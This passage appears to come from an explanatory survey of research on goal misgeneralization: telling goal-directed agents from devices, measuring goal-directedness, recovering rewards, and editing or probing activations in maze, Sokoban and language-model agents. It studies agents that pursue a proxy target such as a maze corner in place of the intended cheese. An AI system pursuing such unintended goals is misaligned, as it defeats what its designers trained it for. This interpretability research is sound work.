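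$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the prior probability of each reward *R* or device *d*. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the observed trajectories are more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

A rough calculation shows how the comparison can favour a goal. A device that chose at random among four directions would take a particular path of 15 moves with a probability of about one in a billion. An agent that always took the shortest route to one of 100 equally likely squares would take that path with a probability of one in 100, if it were the only shortest route to its final square.

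The researchers tried the method in a small grid where every accessible square was a possible goal, and compared four kinds of behaviour. In the table, lower numbers in the middle columns mean the explanation fits better.

| Behaviour | −log *p*<sub>agent</sub> | −log *p*<sub>device</sub> | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal under training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
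| Goes to the wrong square after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after the starting point moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any starting point | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test therefore distinguishes goal misgeneralization from capability failure, which a low score in the game can't do. But the researchers knew the whole grid and could list every possible goal. They did not calculate these probabilities for the networks they trained on CoinRun and the larger mazes.

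### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement over random guessing when one predicts an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function *U*. (Utility here plays the same role as reward.) For agents like the mouse, it is

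$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

|*A*| is the number of available actions, and π<sub>β</sub> is a noisy policy for pursuing *U* that becomes more accurate as β rises from zero. The formula uses whichever β predicts the agent best, so an agent can be clumsy and still get a positive score.

In their example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions.

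A mouse that always flees from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable. This affects the design of tests. Suppose the coin is always on the left and the agent always walks right. The agent scores 0.69 both for the right-hand end and for the coin, which it always avoids. If the coin is instead placed on a random side each time, the score for the coin drops to 0, while the score for the right-hand end stays at 0.69.

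MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on policies whose goals they knew, in a windy 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one side. As they increased the share of random actions from 10% to 90%, the score for the true reward fell towards zero. In a second test, they used optimal policies and enlarged the target from one square to four. The score fell again, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming for it.

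An algorithm also searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. Its score stayed higher as the target grew, because the policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better. The policy was optimal for the whole target, yet the search selected a goal covering only part of it. That goal would predict behaviour well in the same grid, but possibly badly if something blocked the nearest squares.

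MEG depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher measures. An agent pursuing an outcome that nobody measured may seem to have no goal, and any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations observed, and it may be infeasible to calculate in complex environments. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying a network's internal mechanism could eventually avoid some of these problems.

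A high score doesn't separate means from ends either. If an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent intends an outcome by asking whether a different action would become just as good for the agent if that action were also guaranteed to produce the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

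Under this definition, an agent also intends the necessary steps towards its goal. The agent that collected keys to open chests could have intended to get each key, but only as a means. To test this, a researcher could give it enough keys for every chest at the start. If it kept collecting them, it would seem to value keys for their own sake. This conclusion assumes that the agent adapts when a step becomes unnecessary. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test matches an agent's actual intentions only under a strong assumption of this kind. A network that had never started a level with keys might keep collecting them out of habit.

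### Known goals and unknown expectations

An agent can be unpredictable even when we know its goal, because we may not know what it expects its actions to do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility according to an internal model of the world. They assume that this model is right about the effects of the agent's decisions in training, and ask what an observer can predict about the agent's behaviour under new conditions.

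In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and its aim is a good outcome for the patient. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works and how the outcomes vary with blood pressure. Now it has to treat patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the training patients had. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything observed in training but disagree about these patients:

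| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With the second drug, under the first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the second drug, under the second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The system would choose B under the first model and A under the second, and its past behaviour doesn't show which model it has. The models can differ because unmeasured factors affect both blood pressure and recovery, so the patients who happened to have that blood pressure in training may not be typical.

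Bellot and colleagues calculate how far apart such models can be. The system's expected advantage from choosing B over A could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. In a simple case like this, an observer can rule out treatment A only if

$$P_B(z, \text{good}) + P_A(z, \text{bad}) > 1$$

The first term is the share of training patients on treatment B who had blood pressure *z* and a good outcome, and the second is the share of those on treatment A who had blood pressure *z* and a bad outcome. Here the sum is only 0.6 (0.4 + 0.2). If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the sum can exceed 1 only when more than half of the training patients had blood pressure *z*. Inferences from behaviour are therefore safer for conditions that were common in training than for rare ones.

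Observing the system in several environments narrows the range. But if the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out either treatment.

All this assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned a proxy. If the proxy agrees at least 90% of the time when the outcome is good, the guaranteed minimum for B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64, and the minimum for A's advantage falls from −0.8 to −0.82. If nothing is known about how the proxy relates to the outcome, both fall to −1, so the behaviour provides no information. This is a difficult result for anyone studying goal misgeneralization, because they are trying to find out how the proxy relates to the intended goal.

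An agent's world model is easier to infer if the agent accepts different goals as instructions. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover such an agent's model of its environment by giving it choices between goals and recording which one it attempts. The estimate is more accurate for agents that can complete longer sequences of subgoals. The mouse does not take instructions, so an observer cannot use this method on it.

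### Rewards written as code

Modern inverse reinforcement learning often represents the reward as a neural network, which is no easier to read than the policy it is meant to explain. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, recover the reward as a short Python program instead:

1. A language model looks at states from an expert's runs and from random runs, and writes several candidate reward functions.
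2. The system scores each function by how well it gives high values to the expert's states and low values to the others.
3. The language model revises the better functions after seeing states that they scored wrongly, and the cycle repeats.
4. If necessary, the system trains an agent on the best function and adds that agent's runs to the negative examples.

They tested GRACE on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with doors, keys and other objects. With eight expert runs per task, the recovered functions perfectly separated the expert's successful final states from the negative ones in runs the system had not used. The researchers then trained new agents on the recovered rewards and measured how often these agents completed the real task. For comparison, they also trained agents on the true reward and with GAIL, an older imitation method that received 2,000 expert runs per task.

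| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Pick up an object at a given location | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Several tasks with one reward function | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

GRACE usually came close to the true reward. The exception was the matching door, one of three tasks the researchers invented so that the language model could not have seen them. The function for this task also separated the examples perfectly, so it may have been wrong in situations the examples did not cover. It may instead have been correct but hard to learn from. The researchers found this problem in other tasks and fixed it by asking the language model to reward partial progress.

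The method is less suited to complicated inputs. It struggled with a simulated humanoid robot, whose state is a long list of numbers, and Sapora and colleagues expect neural networks to remain better with raw pixels.

Code makes a reward function easy to check. For the mouse, a reader could see whether the program refers to the cheese or to the top-right corner. But if all the runs came from training mazes, both programs would separate the examples equally well, and the language model's assumptions would determine which one it wrote. It would probably write "cheese", the more sensible goal for a mouse in a maze. If the mouse were actually seeking the corner, the program would be readable but wrong. Runs with the cheese elsewhere would correct this, because the mouse would finish in the top-right corner even with no cheese there.

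### Tests on agents with known goals

Apart from attempts to recover rewards from language models, few studies apply inverse reinforcement learning to trained networks whose goals the researchers have established independently. GRACE's expert in BabyAI was a scripted program, and its experts in another test, on a phone's clock app, were people. The tests in "Agents and Devices" and the tests of MEG used grids small enough for exact or nearly exact calculation.

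The preference scores that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents come closest to a reward function inferred from behaviour. The scores predicted the agents' choices well partly because the agents had to choose between two objects in every test maze.

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, tried a harder version of the problem, in which the observer isn't told which moving object is the agent or what actions it takes. They trained a network to reach one edge of a 15-by-15 grid and added a decoy that moved at random. The observing system started with a network trained to collect food and adjusted it to predict what happened on the grid. After 35 episodes, its imitation of the edge-seeking agent performed far better than random movement and nearly as well as the original. The system had therefore picked up the agent's goal in some form, but its output was another network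 with its own Q-values, and a person would still have to work out from those that the goal was to reach the edge.

A more direct test would use a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse that behave identically in the training mazes. Given only runs from those mazes, a sound method should report that the two goals are indistinguishable. It should identify each mouse's goal only when it is also given runs with the cheese away from the corner.

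## Finding and editing goal representations in a policy network

Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every observed maze may still look different inside the network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the targets of a simulated mouse in its network's activations, then edited those activations. They used an agent trained by Langosco and colleagues, a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image in small overlapping patches. The network has no memory, so it chooses each move using only the current image of the maze. In its training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in the five-by-five region at the top right.

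### When this mouse goes for the cheese

Mini and colleagues first tried to predict which target the mouse would choose. They ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had the cheese outside the training region and a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverge. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, to three features of each maze:

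- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The regression predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, while always guessing that it would was 71.4% accurate. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three distances was greater. The distance to the corner contributed most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it only to about 82%.

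If an agent only maximised its discounted reward, its behaviour would depend on the number of steps to the cheese and not on the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance is weaker than for the other two features. Straight-line distance has the opposite sign in a larger regression in their appendix, and its weight was zero or positive in 4 of the 13 networks they compared.

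Neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" describes this mouse well, and in some mazes it goes to neither. Its training also differed from the simplest version of the experiment, in which the cheese is always in the exact corner. Going to the corner would often have missed the cheese even in training, as the researchers point out in the discussion under *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), their first blog post about the project. A mouse that headed for the top right and then for any cheese nearby would have done well, and this is roughly how the trained mouse behaves.

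### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid whose cells roughly correspond to positions in the image. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, looked at the grids, and found 11 channels in which a patch of positive values moved with the cheese.

This shows that the network detects the cheese, as expected. To test whether the channels affect the mouse's moves, the researchers replaced the activations of all 11 with those from another maze and left the other 117 channels alone. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as though its own cheese were there.

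In 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the donor maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. We shouldn't expect 100% in the first case, because the new position may call for the same first move and the mouse sometimes ignores the cheese. The changes in the second case show that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's position that affects behaviour.

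A second measure, the average change in the action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, is less favourable:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, which supports the hypothesis. But about 70% of their effect appeared even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues accept that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's actions. An average over all squares also gives little weight to the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

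### Moving the target by hand

The researchers next chose a square in the maze, found the matching cell in channel 55, one of the 11, and set that single activation to 5.5 at every step. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the area around the chosen square. The edit changed the mouse's destination, but the mouse could still find its way around the walls.

The edit worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner. In a comment on the original post, one of the researchers roughly estimated that editing about 11 activations would succeed half the time for the top-left corner and 14% of the time for the bottom-right corner.

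To measure the effect more carefully, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how strongly the edited policy favoured the direct route to each target:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here *t* is the number of steps on the shortest route and π(*a<sub>i</sub>* | *s<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability of taking the correct step at each square. Taking the *t*th root gives a typical probability per step, which makes near and distant targets comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

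Even at these probabilities, errors accumulate over a route. A mouse that made the right move with probability 0.647 at each step would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move or a pause only 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. It could also arrive after a detour. The edits still increased the probability of reaching a target compared with the unedited network, whether the target was close to the usual route to the corner or far from it.

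Moving the real cheese to a target square worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other circuits for following cheese besides those that use the 11 channels. That is likely, but some of the difference may also come from how crudely the edits imitate real cheese. Each cell of the 16-by-16 grid covers more than one square of the 25-by-25 maze, and an edit sets only one number per channel, while real cheese produces a pattern of values.

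### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Another kind of edit changes all 32,768 activations in that layer at once. To calculate a "cheese vector", the researchers put the mouse on its starting square, recorded the activations with and without the cheese, and took the difference. They then added a multiple α of this vector to the activations *h* at every step:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\big(h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{no cheese}}\big)$$

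With α = −1, the edit subtracts the vector. On the starting square, this exactly reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, an exact match is no longer guaranteed. Still, across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of a similar size made the policy somewhat incoherent, so the effect was not due simply to disturbing the activations.

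Adding the cheese vector, however, did not make the mouse seek cheese more. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the original maze. Both results suggest that the vector mainly encodes that there is cheese at a certain place. Subtracting it would then remove that information, and adding it would add no new information. In several mazes, subtracting the vector did make the mouse behave exactly as if the cheese were missing, but in a few it did not.

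Turner, who supervised the project, describes a "top-right vector" in a follow-up post. To compute it, he altered a maze so that a path led to the extreme top-right corner, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the vector drew the mouse towards the corner, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. Subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing, which Turner could not explain.

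Increasing the vector's strength did not simply increase the mouse's motivation. In one maze, the vector had a minor effect at half strength and a strong effect at full strength, but at twenty times full strength it made the mouse much more likely to go down or left. A vector from a small maze also sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. A small maze fills only part of the image, so its top-right corner may have been near the middle of the larger maze. If so, the vector encoded a position in the image rather than a general instruction to go to the top right.

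Turner repeated the cheese vector method on the other 14 maze agents, which had trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes. It worked on nearly all of them, though the results were less clear for the agent trained with a two-by-two region, which rarely went for the cheese. The agent trained with the cheese always in the exact corner never went out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove.

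### Where the wrong turn appears

Follow-up work on the same network found channels in its last convolutional layer that represent moves. When the values in channel 121 have a large sum, the mouse nearly always goes up. In mazes like those in training, up is then almost always the way to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still goes up about 95% of the time, but usually fails to find it.

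Channel 73 does the same for moves to the right. At decision squares where its total was high, the mouse went right 98% of the time in both kinds of maze. Going right led towards the cheese 98% of the time when the cheese was in the training region, but only 33% of the time when it was elsewhere.

Setting channel 121 to zero confirmed that it influences the mouse. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse found the cheese 52% of the time with the channel set to zero and 40% of the time without the change. If the channel had indicated "up" only when the cheese was up, setting it to zero should have made the mouse find the cheese less often.

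These results show where the misgeneralization appears in the network, but not where it begins, because something in earlier layers makes the channels respond to the route to the corner. They also raise the possibility that the mouse reaches the corner through tendencies to go up and right, without representing the corner as a place, so the evidence for an internal corner target is weaker than for an internal cheese target.

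### Belief or goal?

A reader of the original post asked why the researchers called channel 55 part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Such a belief should change when someone moves the cheese, as channel 55 does.

The researchers replied that any motivation must consist of parts that are not motivations. They used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a target, which follows the cheese if there is any. Under this definition, a channel that supplies the target's position is part of the motivation. They noted that different cheese channels seem to trigger pursuit under slightly different conditions. The reader agreed that changing a belief can redirect behaviour, but doubted that this would give reliable control over an agent with complicated plans.

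The researchers' definition is reasonable, but the reader's distinction still holds. A mouse that fled from cheese might have a channel just like 55, and editing it would drive the mouse away from the chosen square. Chalmers (2025) argues more generally in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding a system's active concepts is not enough to understand it. A system that represents a war may believe that one has started or be trying to start one.

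Knowing what an agent believes helps in working out its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's moves with the best moves on a map decoded from its activations. A move that looks aimless on the real map may make sense if the agent's map is wrong.

An experiment has to distinguish an agent's beliefs from its goals by the different roles they play. When an object moves, the agent's belief about the object's position should change, but the agent's goal should stay the same. That belief should also be available to the agent whatever it is pursuing. Changing the goal should change which object the agent approaches without changing its information about where the objects are.

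This is hard to test with one piece of cheese in the maze. The agents that Brown and Young trained would be better suited, because they have stable preferences between pairs of objects. Suppose that one of them prefers a red cross to a blue ring. A test could go as follows:

1. Fit linear probes that locate the cross and the ring.
2. Find an edit that makes the agent choose the ring.
3. Check that probes after the edited layer still give the correct position for each object.
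4. Keep the edit the same, move the ring, and see whether the agent goes to its new position.

If the edit had only made the agent represent the cross as being where the ring is, it should fail the third step. It should also fail the fourth, because it would lead the agent to the ring's old position. The edit to channel 55 is of this kind, since it specifies a place and the mouse heads there whether or not the place contains anything.

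The test would also need controls. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) edits a policy's record of hidden task states and compares each edit with one of the same size in a random direction. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds comparisons with no edit and with an edit aimed at the wrong target.

The maze experiments show that the network uses the position marked in these channels to choose moves toward it. A probe could not have shown this, though the experiments don't isolate a desire for cheese. By editing the channels, the researchers could choose a new destination and often predict where the mouse would go, in mazes with different walls. Someone who didn't know what the mouse was trained to do could learn from these edits that it tends to approach whatever the channels mark, which is normally cheese.

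### Edits that change which target an agent pursues

Newer work comes closer to the test with two objects. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings of expert agents that visited coloured places in a set order. Some of the agents moved around a grid, and others controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings included observations and actions, but no rewards and no labels for where the agents were heading.

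In the grid world, linear probes could nevertheless decode the current subgoal from the network's activations, and became more accurate as the network observed more of an agent's behaviour. The researchers then froze the network and trained a separate controller for each subgoal *g*. A controller is a matrix *U* that modifies the activations *e* at one layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e$$

Switching on the controllers in the right order made the network complete longer sequences than it had learned from, with the subgoals in new orders. The coloured places and walls changed position between tasks, so a controller for "blue" had to make the network head for blue wherever it was, not for a fixed location. In this respect, switching on a controller is like changing the network's goal.

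Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, but probes could read the subgoal from the middle layers to the last. A researcher who edited the layer where a probe worked best might get a weak effect and wrongly conclude that the network was not using the subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the later layers turn a subgoal into individual movements, so an edit there may come too late.

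This result may not apply to the mouse, for two reasons. First, the researchers trained the controllers on recordings with labelled subgoals, so some of the information about how to pursue a subgoal may be in the controllers themselves. Second, the networks learned by predicting the actions of agents with many goals, and predicting well required inferring which goal an agent was pursuing at each moment. Training a policy on one goal doesn't require this inference, so the policy may not contain a goal representation that researchers can switch.

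An edit can also create a new preference. In *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), researchers train a policy only to reach a goal square with two routes to it, then try to make it prefer one route by shifting its activations. If such a shift works, it shows that the policy can be steered, but the preference came from the researchers.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, propose three tests for an internal goal. It should be present before the action begins, allow different means in different settings, and last until the action is finished. They studied Qwen-2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter language model, as it wrote programs with several steps, such as one that checks a list of words for palindromes. They found that the combined output of 122 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text, encoded the next step.

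When they fed this output into a separate run of the model and asked what operation was under way, the answer was right more than 90% of the time, starting three tokens (words or parts of words) before the code for the step began. Transplanting the output from a Python program into a C++ program made the model perform the same operation in C++ in up to 96% of cases, and in about 87% on average. Another language model judged the answers and the code, giving credit for partial matches.

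The encoding stayed recognisable while the model wrote the step, but became less so towards the end. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model repeatedly rereads the goal from the instructions and compares it with the code written so far, rather than carrying the goal forward.

As in the maze network, the information was redundant. When the researchers stopped the 122 heads from reading the instructions, the model could usually still carry out the next step, but its performance fell sharply when they did the same to 250 heads. The transplants show that the encoding controls what the model does, while the setting determines the details. But the instructions had stated every step, so the method recovered goals that the researchers already knew, and finding an unstated goal would be a harder test.

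Other researchers have looked for representations of an agent's planned route. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses linear probes to decode planned moves in the box-pushing game Sokoban.

### Can goals be read from the weights?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that a network contains a goal to be found. They argue that different systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms, and that one system may have several mechanisms for it. A probe that detects cheese-seeking in one mouse may therefore fail on another.

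They also argue that a goal depends partly on the world outside the agent. For example, a mouse could be searching for cheese while representing only "something yellow". It is also unclear how specifically to describe a goal, since a mouse that wants cheese may want this piece, any piece, or to stop being hungry.

To support their case, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then gave the networks' raw weights to a second classifier, which had to identify the task each network had learned. Both linear and non-linear versions of this classifier did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations could explain this result, but conclude that goals are not directly encoded and that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable in this way.

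The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion, because a network's weights completely determine its outputs. If the two groups of networks sorted points differently, running them on the same test points could distinguish them. Otherwise, the two "goals" had produced no difference for any method to find.

There is also a simple reason why raw weights can be misleading. Suppose that a linear network has one hidden layer, with weights *W*<sub>1</sub> into it and *W*<sub>2</sub> out of it. Reversing the sign of every weight changes nothing:

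$$(-W_2)(-W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1\, x$$

The two networks do exactly the same thing, but all their weights have opposite signs. Random starting weights make both versions about equally likely, so a linear classifier has almost nothing consistent to learn from the weights. A non-linear one would have to learn to multiply the two sets of weights together. This problem does not arise when researchers fit a probe to the activations of one network, because the weights stay fixed while the inputs vary.

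This result therefore doesn't affect the experiments on the maze network. Those experiments also show that at least one target can be recovered from activations, because editing the channels changed the mouse's destination. But they support Rajcic and Søgaard's point that mechanisms vary, since this one network seems to have several circuits for following cheese, and Turner had to calculate a new cheese vector for each network.

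The argument about "something yellow" is a good reason to test any label researchers give to an internal representation. In a real example, Langosco and colleagues' agent chose a yellow gem over a red line. If a probe found "yellow" in its network, that label would predict the agent's behaviour in a new maze better than the name of the object it was trained to reach.

The weights still matter for finding a goal. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones. A network would encode the first in its activations and the second in its weights. The cheese's position changes from maze to maze, so it has to be in the activations. A standing tendency to approach cheese could be the same in every maze, and then no activations would vary with it for a probe to detect. The tendency would lie in how the later layers respond to the channels that mark the cheese.

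Comparing Langosco and colleagues' networks could test this idea. The agent trained with the cheese in the exact corner ignores cheese elsewhere. If its network also has channels that track the cheese, those channels are not enough to make an agent seek it, and the difference between the two agents must lie in how the rest of the network uses those channels.

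## Decoding an agent's plans

The channels that mark the cheese in the maze network show where the mouse may be heading, but not how it will try to get there. A plan, meaning a series of future actions that a network represents before carrying them out, would show both. Suppose a researcher decodes a route from the mouse's activations before its first move, and the route goes past the side passage with the cheese and ends in the top-right corner. The route is evidence that the mouse is heading for the corner. It would be just as informative if something blocked the mouse halfway, when its behaviour alone would show only that it had stopped at a wall.

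But one plan can serve several goals. In a training maze, the route to the corner is also the route to the cheese. Even when the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse may go to the corner because it expects to find cheese there. A step may also be only a means to a goal, like collecting a key to open a chest. The plans an agent considers and rejects can help identify its goals, because whatever makes it prefer one plan to another is part of what it is pursuing.

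### Probing a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that carries activations over from one time step to the next. Before every move, its three layers each run for three rounds of computation, called "ticks". The agent is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no model of how the environment responds to actions and no search procedure. Earlier researchers had found that such agents solve more levels when they have extra time to compute. This suggested that they plan, but learned rules of thumb might have produced the same effect.

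Each layer has an 8-by-8 grid of activations that matches the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

The answer in each case is up, down, left, right or never. The researchers could label a square only after the episode, based on what the agent had done. Using the agent's behavior as the label gives plan probes an advantage over value probes, whose labels depend on what a researcher counts as success. A plan probe fitted to the corner-seeking mouse would learn to predict routes to the corner.

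Each probe has a list of weights, *w<sub>k</sub>*, for each answer *k*. It applies each list to the square's 32 activations, *g<sub>x,y</sub>*, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

The researchers fitted the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. They measured performance by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five possible answers. Accuracy would have been misleading because the agent never visits most squares. If 80% of the labels were "never", a probe that always predicted "never" would be 80% accurate but have a macro F1 of 0.18.

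A probe might also succeed by working out a sensible plan from the layout of the board. To check this, the researchers trained similar probes on the raw observation, and these did far worse. Letting the probes see the eight neighbouring squares as well helped the ones on the raw observation considerably, but made little difference to the ones on the activations. The network therefore seems to store its predictions about each square at that square. A probe with 160 weights and a view of one square also has little scope to solve the puzzle by itself. (For a similar reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* decodes every step of a language model's plan at once, so that the decoder cannot build later steps on earlier ones.)

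### How the plans form

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, and the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. From tick to tick, some routes grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several could grow at the same time. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard way of finding a route by working from both ends until the two halves meet.

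The agent also seemed to reject bad plans. In one level, the arrows first showed a short route that pushed a box down into a corridor and then right along it. But the box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have got behind it to push it right, or reached another box on the far side. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked. In another level, the agent changed which box it would push to which target.

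These examples come from levels that the researchers designed to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the agent plans this way. A larger experiment supports this interpretation. In 1,000 episodes, the researchers kept the agent still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' macro F1 rose during that time, so the decoded plan increasingly matched what the agent went on to do. This alone doesn't show that the plan improved, since an agent that had settled on a bad plan would also follow it. However, the researchers also tested versions of the agent from different points in training. The better the probes could decode a version's plans, the more additional levels that version solved when given extra time to compute.

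The decoded plans often contained mistakes, usually in the agent's own path rather than in the boxes' routes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent mainly plans where the boxes will go and then fills in its own movements.

### Making the agent take the longer route

To find out whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers wrote new ones into its activations. The weights *w<sub>k</sub>* that a probe uses to detect an answer also give a direction in activation space, so adding them should make the network represent that answer for the square:

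$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing the last box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

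| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: trained probe | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes' vectors did much better on average at every layer. But the random vectors' success rates on the agent's path had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points, so some of them must have worked fairly often. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can make the long one look better. The result for boxes in the third layer is the hardest to explain this way, because random vectors hardly ever worked there.

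Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent plans, and the evidence for that is strong. But the edits changed only how the agent pursued its goal, since the boxes still finished on the targets in every successful run. An edit to the goal itself would have made the agent push the boxes somewhere else.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied networks of the same design in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found a plan representation that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time to compute. Someone judging by its behaviour alone might think the agent was confused or was pacing for its own sake.

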